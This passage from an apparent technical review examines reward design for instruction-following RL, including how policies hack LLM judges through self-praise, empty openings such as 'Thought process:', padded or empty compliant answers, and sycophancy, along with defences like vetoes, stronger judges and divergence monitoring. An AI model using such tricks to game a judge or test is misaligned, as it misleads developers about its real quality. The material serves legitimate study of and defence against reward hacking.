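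A constraint checker can block this exploit when the prompt sets an upper limit on length. A response to the leaves prompt can't become much longer without breaking the three-sentence limit. Other constraints leave plenty of room for padding, and a minimum word count requires more text.

### Self-praise and warm wishes

A response can also raise its judge score by containing self-praise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such exploits by adding known biases to a judge. The reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, the instruction-following data from VERIF.

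The next table shows when each exploit became established and how the finished models scored on IFBench, which measures constraint following, and on two benchmarks that use judges.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploit took hold | IFBench | WritingBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.7 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| None | – | 33.3 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | 3.9 | 9.5 |
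| A fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | 3.9 | 10.5 |

Without a bonus, training slightly improved constraint satisfaction, but each bonus pushed it below its original level. Self-praise did the most damage, although the policy took longest to learn it. Early in training, self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, so the ordinary judge's score discouraged it. The chosen words were slightly more common in good responses, so rewarding those responses also reinforced the words.

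The fourth feature was a phrase of blessing or good wishes, which is closer to flattery. On health questions, the policy began exploiting it at step 68 and ended with a HealthBench score of 43.2, compared with 47.4 without the bonus. On VerInstruct, the policy never learned to exploit it, perhaps because such phrases rarely occur in answers to those prompts.

These biases were artificial, and a bonus of 0.5 may be larger than any real judge's preference. But *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar exploit without an added bonus. Responses from policies trained on rubrics included claims that their answers were correct, and judges could give those responses high scores. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer rank the responses within those groups.

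### Openings without an answer

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these as correct, even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

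The team then tested ten such responses, including a colon and a single blank space, on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. The next table gives the share that each judge wrongly accepted. The last column shows each judge's agreement with human verdicts on ordinary responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
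|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

High agreement with people on ordinary responses doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter version but accepted five times as many empty responses. Claude 4 Sonnet's average acceptance rate was 12.4%, but on one set of mathematics problems it accepted a blank space 57.7% of the time.

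### Two cases from released models

DeepSeek encountered reward hacking while developing its reasoning model R1. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover later models), the first reinforcement learning stage used only rule-based rewards, and the second added reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero, the earlier version, to prevent reward hacking.

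*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. If the reward model has systematic biases, the policy can earn high scores with responses that people wouldn't prefer. In DeepSeek's experiments, reward hacking coincided with worse performance on complex reasoning tasks.

OpenAI had a more public failure with its GPT-4o update of April 25, 2025, which made the model noticeably sycophantic. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

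A simple sum would have this effect even if the main reward stayed the same, so a developer can weaken an existing safeguard just by adding another reward. If the second reward is unrelated to the first and varies as much between responses, the first reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71 by Ichihara and colleagues' formula. With four such rewards in total, it falls to 0.5.

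OpenAI's evaluations before release didn't catch the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that the company launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials had a similar weakness to the new reward, because both relied on users' immediate reactions.

### How reliably judges check constraints

The exploits described so far mostly concern general quality, but many training rewards also use judges for constraints that code can't check. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges and reward models on this task. The benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with human labels or code checks for each constraint. All the responses to an instruction come from the same model, as they do in GRPO, so the judge can't rely on stylistic differences between models.

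The main measure is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge ranks the responses correctly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model judge, scored 0.609 when checking one constraint at a time, while people scored 0.755. If we ignore ties, these scores mean Gemini ordered about 80% of pairs correctly and people about 88%.

Judges that developers have used in training did much worse. QwQ-32B, the judge in VERIF, scored 0.356. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, RLMR's verifier, scored 0.181, or about 59% of pairs. It was especially poor at recognizing violations. Its F1 score on them, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.25, compared with 0.74 for people. RLMR's penalty depends on the verifier recognizing violations, though the verifier may do better there because RLMR uses a different prompt for creative writing.

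Dedicated reward models scored 0.133 at most, which suggests that a reward model can't replace a constraint checker. When Weng and colleagues trained with only the Skywork reward model, writing improved but IFEval scores did not, which supports the same conclusion. The low benchmark scores don't show that reward models are bad at measuring quality, because the benchmark excludes pairs whose writing quality or style differs greatly.

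Judges did best on numbers and formats, which code can often check, and worst on style and on whether a response suits its situation. Accuracy also fell as the number of constraints grew and when stronger models wrote the responses. More computation helped somewhat. A majority vote over five verdicts raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, while turning off its reasoning lowered it to 0.284.

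### Whether judged constraints help

If judges miss so many violations, developers might do better to train only on constraints that code can check. Zeng and colleagues compared hard and soft constraints using VerInstruct, where only 22.3% of prompts have hard constraints. The table gives average scores on five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Both |
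|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on hard constraints alone beat the mixture for two of the four models and did worse for the other two, although the paper's abstract says it is consistently better. On CFBench, which includes many soft constraints, the mixture scored as high or higher for all four. The results show that training on soft constraints alone is worse, and that the larger, mixed dataset adds little to a small set of hard constraints.

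Peng and colleagues found a much larger benefit from judged constraints in VERIF, where removing the judge lowered the IFEval and CFBench scores by roughly 10 points or more. The two results may be compatible, because adding a judge helps more when the alternative is no reward at all. Removing the judge in VERIF left most of the constraints in the data without a reward, while Zeng and colleagues trained only on prompts that code could score.

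The judge's errors partly explain the weakness of soft constraints. When Qwen3-32B checked all of a prompt's constraints at once, it caught only 20.9% of the responses that human labels marked as violating soft constraints. Checking the constraints one at a time raised this to 54.7%. The model trained only on soft constraints received about 4% more reward during training than the model trained only on hard constraints, but scored about 2% lower on the tests, which suggests that it was exploiting the judge.

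Zeng and colleagues also tested random errors by changing some of the code checkers' results to passes. Changing up to 10% of rewards this way didn't hurt performance. A real judge with the same error rate could do more harm, because its errors follow patterns that a policy can learn.

The preferred method keeps at most one soft constraint per prompt and drops prompts that never earn a reward in a short trial run. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average to 64.8. Most of the gain came from dropping the unrewarded prompts, which brought the average to 62.7. Limiting the soft constraints added the last two points.

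### What a misled judge does to each combination

The harm from an overrated response depends on how a developer combines the scores. Suppose a reward model gives the four responses about leaves scores of 7.1, 1, 9 and 2, as in the earlier example with a cutoff. The policy then finds a wording that raises the score of B, the three empty sentences, to 8 or even 30. The next table shows the advantages of B and of A, the good explanation, under five rules.

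| Rule | A, if B scores 8 | B, if B scores 8 | A, if B scores 30 | B, if B scores 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's result plus raw score | +0.37 | +0.68 | −0.40 | +1.68 |
| Product | +0.88 | +1.12 | −0.18 | +1.68 |
| RLMR's penalty, gap of 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.94 | −0.46 | +1.68 |
| Cutoff at 7 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| HERO's bands, width 0.05 | +0.90 | +1.09 | +0.90 | +1.09 |

The sum rewards higher scores without limit. Once B reaches 30, it raises the group's average so much that GRPO penalizes the good explanation. The product has the same problem among responses that pass the checker.

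RLMR adds no penalty in this case because the inflated score already puts the responses that break the limit below the average. As a result, A ends up with a lower advantage than C, the five-sentence explanation.

A cutoff or a band caps the gain, much as CALIF's fixed bonus does, so a score of 30 adds no more reward than a score of 8. But B only has to score above 7 to get the full bonus, which raises its advantage from −0.15 to +1.00. HERO's bands give the reward model so little influence that B already had an advantage of +0.90 when it was scored correctly. Judges with a maximum score, such as 10, also limit the gain under a sum or product.

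When a gate requires the judge's approval, a bad response that meets the constraint earns the full reward if the judge mistakenly accepts it. Suppose 60% of real explanations stay within three sentences and the judge accepts 90% of those, so 54% earn the reward. The empty sentences always meet the limit, so they earn more on average than real explanations if the judge accepts more than 54% of them. If it accepts less than 54%, real explanations earn more, so even an imperfect gate can work.

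The order in which the rewards are gated also matters. If responses earn their quality score even when they fail the constraint check, a policy can ignore the constraint and exploit the judge instead.

### Criteria and vetoes against known exploits

Developers who recognize an exploit can add a rule against it. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), policies learned to mislead the judge by including irrelevant text and long evaluations of themselves, and the developers added rubric criteria that penalize such text. This may not be enough if the rubric score is the sum of its criteria. With ten equally weighted criteria, a response that includes a self-evaluation loses 0.1 points on the criterion against it, but gains 0.3 if the self-evaluation wins credit on three others.

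A *veto* removes that trade-off. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the result of each anti-hacking criterion:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \prod_{j} s_j$$

Each $s_j$ is 0 if the response shows that exploit and 1 otherwise, so a single detected exploit makes the whole reward 0. *CARE* cites earlier veto-style rewards, including one by Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*.

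*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a milder version for image generation. When a detector finds a known exploit, the method sets a positive preference reward to zero but leaves a negative one unchanged. It gives no extra reward for avoiding the exploit, which keeps the policy from optimizing for the detector.

If the detector wrongly flags a good response, *CARE*'s veto takes away its whole reward, so GRPO will probably penalize it. The milder veto removes only the positive preference reward, but it does less to discourage real exploits, since an overrated response with a reward of zero may not become less likely.

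Both vetoes, like the trap instructions in *IFDECORATOR*, depend on detecting the exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair weaknesses in rubrics before training. In tests with three policies, it outperformed competing methods on 13 of 15 measures, but this is only indirect evidence that it reduces exploitation.

### Better judges

Stronger judges substantially reduce exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits on medical questions, a share that didn't rise during training. The stronger judge also reduced the loss in overall quality, which the panel rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific ones.

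A larger judge model isn't always harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to empty openings, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges accepted more of them. Adding reasoning and majority voting lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average acceptance rate of these openings from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

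Training the judge for its task worked much better. An existing judge, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 labeled examples, accepted 1.1% of the empty responses on average and 11.5% in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples in which the response was only the opening sentence of a solution and the correct verdict was no. This lowered the rates to 0.1% and 2.9%, with almost no loss of agreement with people. The test phrases didn't appear in the training data, but a policy under training could still find other weaknesses.

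Giving the judge less information can help too. Removing the question and leaving only the response and the correct answer cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning, where a judge often needs to see the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes limiting what the judge sees one of its design rules, along with using code in place of a judge wherever possible.

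### Judges kept out of training

A judge that supplies the reward can't reliably show whether a policy has learned to exploit it. In its clinical experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had judges compare answers from before and after training without using a rubric. Two independent judges preferred the answers from before training, DeepSeek V4 Pro in about two-thirds of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge also preferred them, but by a smaller margin.

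However, independent judges can share a bias. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment, the self-praising model had the lowest IFBench score but the highest Arena-Hard score, perhaps because its style also earned higher scores from the Arena-Hard judge. Benchmarks scored by code avoid this problem but can't measure answer quality.

Tracking scores throughout training gives better evidence of gaming than a single test at the end. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant difference in leniency between the judges couldn't cause this divergence.

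Developers may also be able to detect the turning point without a second judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the policy was to give those answers when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Across the four main runs, changes in the gap had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so developers could not have used it to tell that the runs with the weaker judge should have stopped earlier.

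## What released models used

Developers of released models often describe their rewards as "mixed" or "hybrid", which can mean two things. In *combined scoring*, a checker and a quality signal score the same response, as in the methods described so far. In *task mixing*, developers train on several sets of prompts at once. A checker scores responses to constrained prompts, and a judge or reward model scores responses to ordinary chat prompts.

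### What task mixing can and can't teach

GRPO compares a response only with other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a training run includes two versions of the leaves prompt, one with the three-sentence limit, scored by the checker, and one without it, scored by a judge. The judge gives three empty sentences a low score, so training on that version makes them less likely. But on the version with the limit, they earn the same reward as a good three-sentence explanation, however many judged prompts the run contains. GRPO favors better answers among those that meet the limit only if the checker's score is combined with a quality score on that same prompt.

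Task mixing can still help, because both kinds of prompts update the same weights. A policy that learns to explain things properly on judged prompts will probably do so on constrained prompts too, at least at first. If the policy gives an empty response to a constrained prompt 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one. If the judged prompts reduce the rate to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups do, so there are few chances for GRPO to reinforce an empty response.

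This protection may not last, because the policy can learn to give empty answers only when a prompt has a constraint, as suggested earlier for OLMo 3. Let $u$ be the log-odds of an empty answer on judged prompts, and $u + w$ the log-odds on constrained ones. The judge's reward pushes $u$ down. If empty answers always pass the check and real explanations pass 60% of the time, the checker's reward pushes $u + w$ up, which can happen by raising $w$ alone. Adding judged prompts may delay this shift but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

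### Tülu 3: checks alone, stopped early

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the RLVR in IF-RLVR. In its final reinforcement learning stage, a response earned 10 points if it passed the check and 0 otherwise. Half of the 29,946 training prompts had constraints from IFEval's list, and the other half were mathematics problems. The reward contained no quality signal, and the training included no chat prompts with judged responses.

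The team trained with PPO and subtracted the penalty for moving away from the reference policy directly from the reward:

$$R = 10V - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Under GRPO, the number of points for a pass often cancels out, but here it determines how far the policy can move before the divergence penalty outweighs the reward. The final 8-billion-parameter model used a $\beta$ of 0.05, so the 10 points for one pass offset the penalty for 200 units of divergence. The team chose 10 points after pilot experiments and didn't tune the value further.

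The developers also tried adding a reward model's score to the check, and advise against it. They tested six penalty strengths, but only on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The check alone gave better GSM8K results, and adding the reward model made the average over all benchmarks noisier. These results are weak evidence about constraints, because the GSM8K check compares the final number with the correct answer, which already measures most of what the user wants. Checking that an explanation has three sentences doesn't measure how good it is, so a reward model has much more to contribute there.

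The reward model did prove useful in another role. Using it as the starting point for PPO's reward-estimating network gave the best results.

Early stopping limited how much the released models changed. The team tested the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and released a checkpoint from before the end of training, chosen for its results on IFEval and MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. Some runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but did worse on other tests. The released 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.3 points on IFEval and 1.0 on AlpacaEval 2. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed very close to its starting point, gaining 0.6 points on IFEval and 0.2 on AlpacaEval 2.

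Pyatkin and colleagues later got much larger compliance gains from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12.2 points. Their prompts and algorithm also differed from Tülu 3's, so Tülu 3's stable chat quality can't be attributed to early stopping alone.

### Compliance and quality in Tülu 3's preference data

Tülu 3 scored compliance and quality on the same response before reinforcement learning, while preparing preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4o rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one.

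Instruction following therefore counted for a quarter of the score. A response rated 2 for instruction following and 5 for everything else averages 4.25. It would beat a response that follows every instruction but gets 3 for helpfulness and 4 each for honesty and truthfulness, which averages 4.0.

The team then tried adding code checks to the judge's choice. They generated more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with IFEval constraints and kept a pair only if the preferred response passed. About 26,000 pairs remained, so the preferred response had failed in roughly 60% of cases. Training on the filtered pairs raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The final mixture used unchecked pairs instead.

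One possible reason for the small gain is that DPO learns from the difference between two responses. The filter required the preferred response to comply but didn't require the rejected one to fail. If both complied, the model learned nothing about the constraint from that pair.

In another set of nearly 20,000 preference pairs, the two responses differed mainly in compliance. Both addressed the request, but only the preferred one met every constraint. To create the pairs, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and a response to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response for the original. Adding these pairs clearly improved IFEval scores with little harm to the average score. Because the preferred responses were real answers, the pairs gave the model no incentive to meet constraints without answering the request.

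### OLMo 3: separate rewards in one run

OLMo 3 is the clearest example of task mixing. It used checkers for constrained prompts and a judge for chat prompts. For some chat prompts, the judge compared the response with a reference answer, and for others it judged the response alone.

The reward formula doesn't weight compliance against quality, so the balance depends partly on the number of prompts of each type. The Think models' mixture had 30,186 constraint prompts and 21,387 chat prompts, while the Instruct models' mixture had 38,000 constraint prompts and 49,950 chat prompts. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on AlpacaEval 2 still fell, despite the large share of chat prompts.

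The size of the reward differences also matters, because OLMo 3's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses to a constraint prompt pass, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the judge gives half the responses to a chat prompt 0.7 and the other half 0.8, their advantages are only ±0.05. Standard GRPO would give ±1 in both cases. In this example, the advantages are ten times as large for the constraint prompt as for the chat prompt, so counting prompts understates the checker's influence.

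The developers removed the division for a different reason. It enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses get the same reward, and these prompts are often too easy or too hard to be useful.

Besides the AlpacaEval comparison described earlier, the training rewards give some support to mixing tasks. Training on a single kind of task produced higher rewards on that task than training on the mixture, but benchmark results were no better. The developers suggest that mixing reduces over-optimization, which fits the idea that shared weights slow the learning of shortcuts. But the mixture didn't prevent the worse answers to constrained prompts that Yoon and colleagues found.

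The team tested few mixture proportions because reinforcement learning runs were too expensive. They tried datasets separately for 500 to 1,000 steps, occasionally tested the whole mixture, and reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Nemotron 3: specialist teachers

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models also use task mixing. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training on them in stages. For the smaller Nano model, a generative reward model, which is a language model trained to judge responses, provided the feedback on chat (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The developers chose it because such models generalize better than ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which should reduce reward hacking.

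The developers first trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning on about fifteen kinds of tasks, including chat and instruction following. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, so an even split would give each kind of task only about 34 prompts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives this dilution as a reason for adding a stage in which the developers trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and used them to improve the main model.

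One teacher model specialized in instruction following and factuality. Programs or a judge checked whether its responses followed instructions, including strict formats and instructions that changed during a conversation. The teacher also earned a reward for declining to answer when uncertain, and the developers adjusted this reward during training to balance accuracy against false answers.

The developers added human-preference data to this teacher's training to prevent "behavioral collapse", and report that it helped preserve response quality, which is the usual reason for mixing tasks. Their wording suggests that the preference data had separate prompts, but they may have combined both kinds of score on the same prompts. Their account of this teacher doesn't include data proportions, reward weights or a comparison run without the added data.

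The teachers then trained the main model through *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another. The main model wrote a response, and the teacher for that kind of task scored every token. The advantage of token $t$ was

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent copy of the main model. If the main model gives a token a probability of 0.25, the advantage is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 0.5 and −0.92 when the teacher gives it 0.1.

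This step keeps the tasks separate because each set of prompts has its own teacher. The chat teacher doesn't score responses to the instruction-following teacher's prompts. If the instruction-following teacher has learned to meet constraints with empty answers, the main model learns to imitate those answers.

The IFBench score rose from 62.3 to 78.4 during the mixed reinforcement learning stage and to 81.7 after two rounds of distillation, close to the teacher's 83.0. On MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, the score rose from 53.3 to 60.3 and then to 63.8. Most of the compliance gain came before distillation. Neither score measures how well the model answers IFBench's requests, the weakness Yoon and colleagues identified.

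The chat teacher's quality signal came from a reward model. NVIDIA's developers noticed that larger, more capable policies exploited the reward model more, especially when it was smaller than the policy. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect, but they studied much smaller models. NVIDIA's developers responded by training a new reward model from Ultra itself. It compares two responses and can judge them by stated principles, so the developers could target a weakness by changing the principles without retraining the reward model.

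### Hybrid rewards in other open-weight models

The descriptions of several other models list the kinds of reward used but don't specify whether they apply to the same response. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes feedback from rules, people and models in its general reinforcement learning stage. The human feedback comes through a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. The annotators considered instruction following along with safety and factual correctness, so the reward model's score already partly reflects how well a response follows instructions.

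GLM-4.5's developers also trained on instruction following without the other general tasks. During this training, the score on SysBench-ISR, a measure of instruction following, rose along with the reward. The developers credit the hybrid feedback with reducing reward hacking.

The curve is evidence against one kind of hacking, in which the reward rises but the model gets no better at following instructions. It is much weaker evidence against literal compliance, since measured compliance also rose in Pyatkin and colleagues' checker-only training. A curve of response quality on the same prompts would have tested the claim more directly.

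Its successor, described in *GLM-5* (2026), uses rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The developers say that rules are precise but cover only what code can express, while outcome reward models train efficiently but are easier to exploit. They say they combine the three because different tasks have different needs, which suggests task mixing. But they also group instruction-following failures, factual errors and clumsy language under "foundational correctness", which could mean that one response gets several scores.

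The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of reward in Qwen3's general reinforcement learning stage. Rule-based rewards covered tasks such as instruction following and formatting. For other responses, either Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored it.

The Qwen3 developers argue that well-designed rules prevent reward hacking because they judge correctness precisely. That is reasonable for an answer with one correct value, but a precise sentence counter still accepts three empty sentences. Their judge also accepted most of the empty openings in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

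The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards for questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and a reward model for the rest. To make the reward model more reliable, the developers trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward. DeepSeek V4 followed about a year and a half later, so V3's design can't explain V4's reply of "No. 0 1 2 3 4".

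Some developers used rule-based rewards without any quality signal. The reinforcement learning rewards in *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) cover output format, mathematics, instruction following, code and tool use. The instruction-following part used 14,000 prompts with checkable constraints on content, format, length and structure. The paper reports a significant improvement in following user instructions, but this reward, like others based only on checkers, does not measure response quality.

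### The designs side by side

The next table compares these models with the research methods from earlier sections. A dash means that the description doesn't specify that detail. "Share" means the fraction of constraints or checks that a response passes.

| Model or method | Checker score | Quality signal | Combination | Weights or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tulu 3* | All or nothing | None | Checker only | 10 points for a pass |
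| OLMo 3 | All or nothing | Judge on chat prompts | Task mixing | No reward weights; prompt counts published |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | – | Generative reward model | Task mixing, then distillation | – |
| *GLM-4.5* | – | Reward model and AI feedback | – | – |
| *GLM-5* | – | Outcome and generative reward models | – | – |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | – | Judge or reward model | – | – |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | – | Reward model | Task mixing | – |
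| *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* | – | None | Checker only | – |
| Peng and colleagues, agentic reward | Share | Reward model, factuality check | Sum | All weights 1 |
| Peng and colleagues, VERIF | All or nothing | Judge, for soft constraints only | Average | Equal weights |
| Weng and colleagues | Share | Rubric and overall judge score | Weighted average | Overall score's weight falls from 1 to 0 |
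| Pyatkin and colleagues, mixed reward | Sum over constraints | Reward model | Gate with a cutoff | Cutoff 7; +1 or −0.5 |
| *IFDECORATOR* | All or nothing | Judge's intent check | Every check must pass | None needed |
| Liao and colleagues, RLMR | All or nothing, from a judge | Writing reward model | Penalty set for each group | Gap usually 0.5 |
| Tao and colleagues, HERO | Correct or incorrect | Reward model | Separate bands | Band setting 0.05 or 0.1 |
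| Yoon and colleagues, CALIF | Share | Likelihood given the request alone | Bonus within a range | Bonus 0.1; range set for each prompt |

All eight research methods score the same response with both a constraint checker and a quality signal, although VERIF's judge covers only soft constraints. None of the eight released models was clearly trained this way with reinforcement learning on constrained prompts. However, OpenAI used the approach for safety when training GPT-5, so it isn't limited to small experiments.

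The computation needed for judging may be one reason for the difference. In OLMo 3's Think mixture, the judge scored responses to about 20% of the prompts. Judging the constrained responses as well would have raised this to 49%, or about 2.4 times as many. A likelihood score would add less computation, but Yoon and colleagues published CALIF after these models had finished training.

Methods that add scores or bonuses mostly use checkers that give partial credit, while methods that put compliance first mostly use all-or-nothing checkers. This makes sense because partial credit can weaken a gate. Pyatkin and colleagues' mixed reward is the exception, since it sums over constraints and then applies a gate.

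Only two of the eight released-model descriptions give weights for their rewards, those for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, both from Ai2. Weights matter less when each prompt has only one reward, as in DeepSeek V3, because the balance between rewards then depends on the proportion of prompts that use each one. The research methods are more specific, though Pyatkin and colleagues omit the multipliers inside their checker reward. Even when rewards are simply added, the weight can determine whether training reinforces an empty response, so a list of signals isn't enough to predict what a model will learn.

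Public code fills some of these gaps. Pyatkin and colleagues released their training constraints, prompts and code, and Ai2's training software is also public. NVIDIA used its NeMo Gym library to build the environments for one of Ultra's teachers, which specialized in structured output and formatting. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another model, lists NeMo Gym as an open-source collection of environments and verifiers. A developer can inspect how such a library checks a response, but reproducing a model also requires the settings and prompt proportions from its training run.
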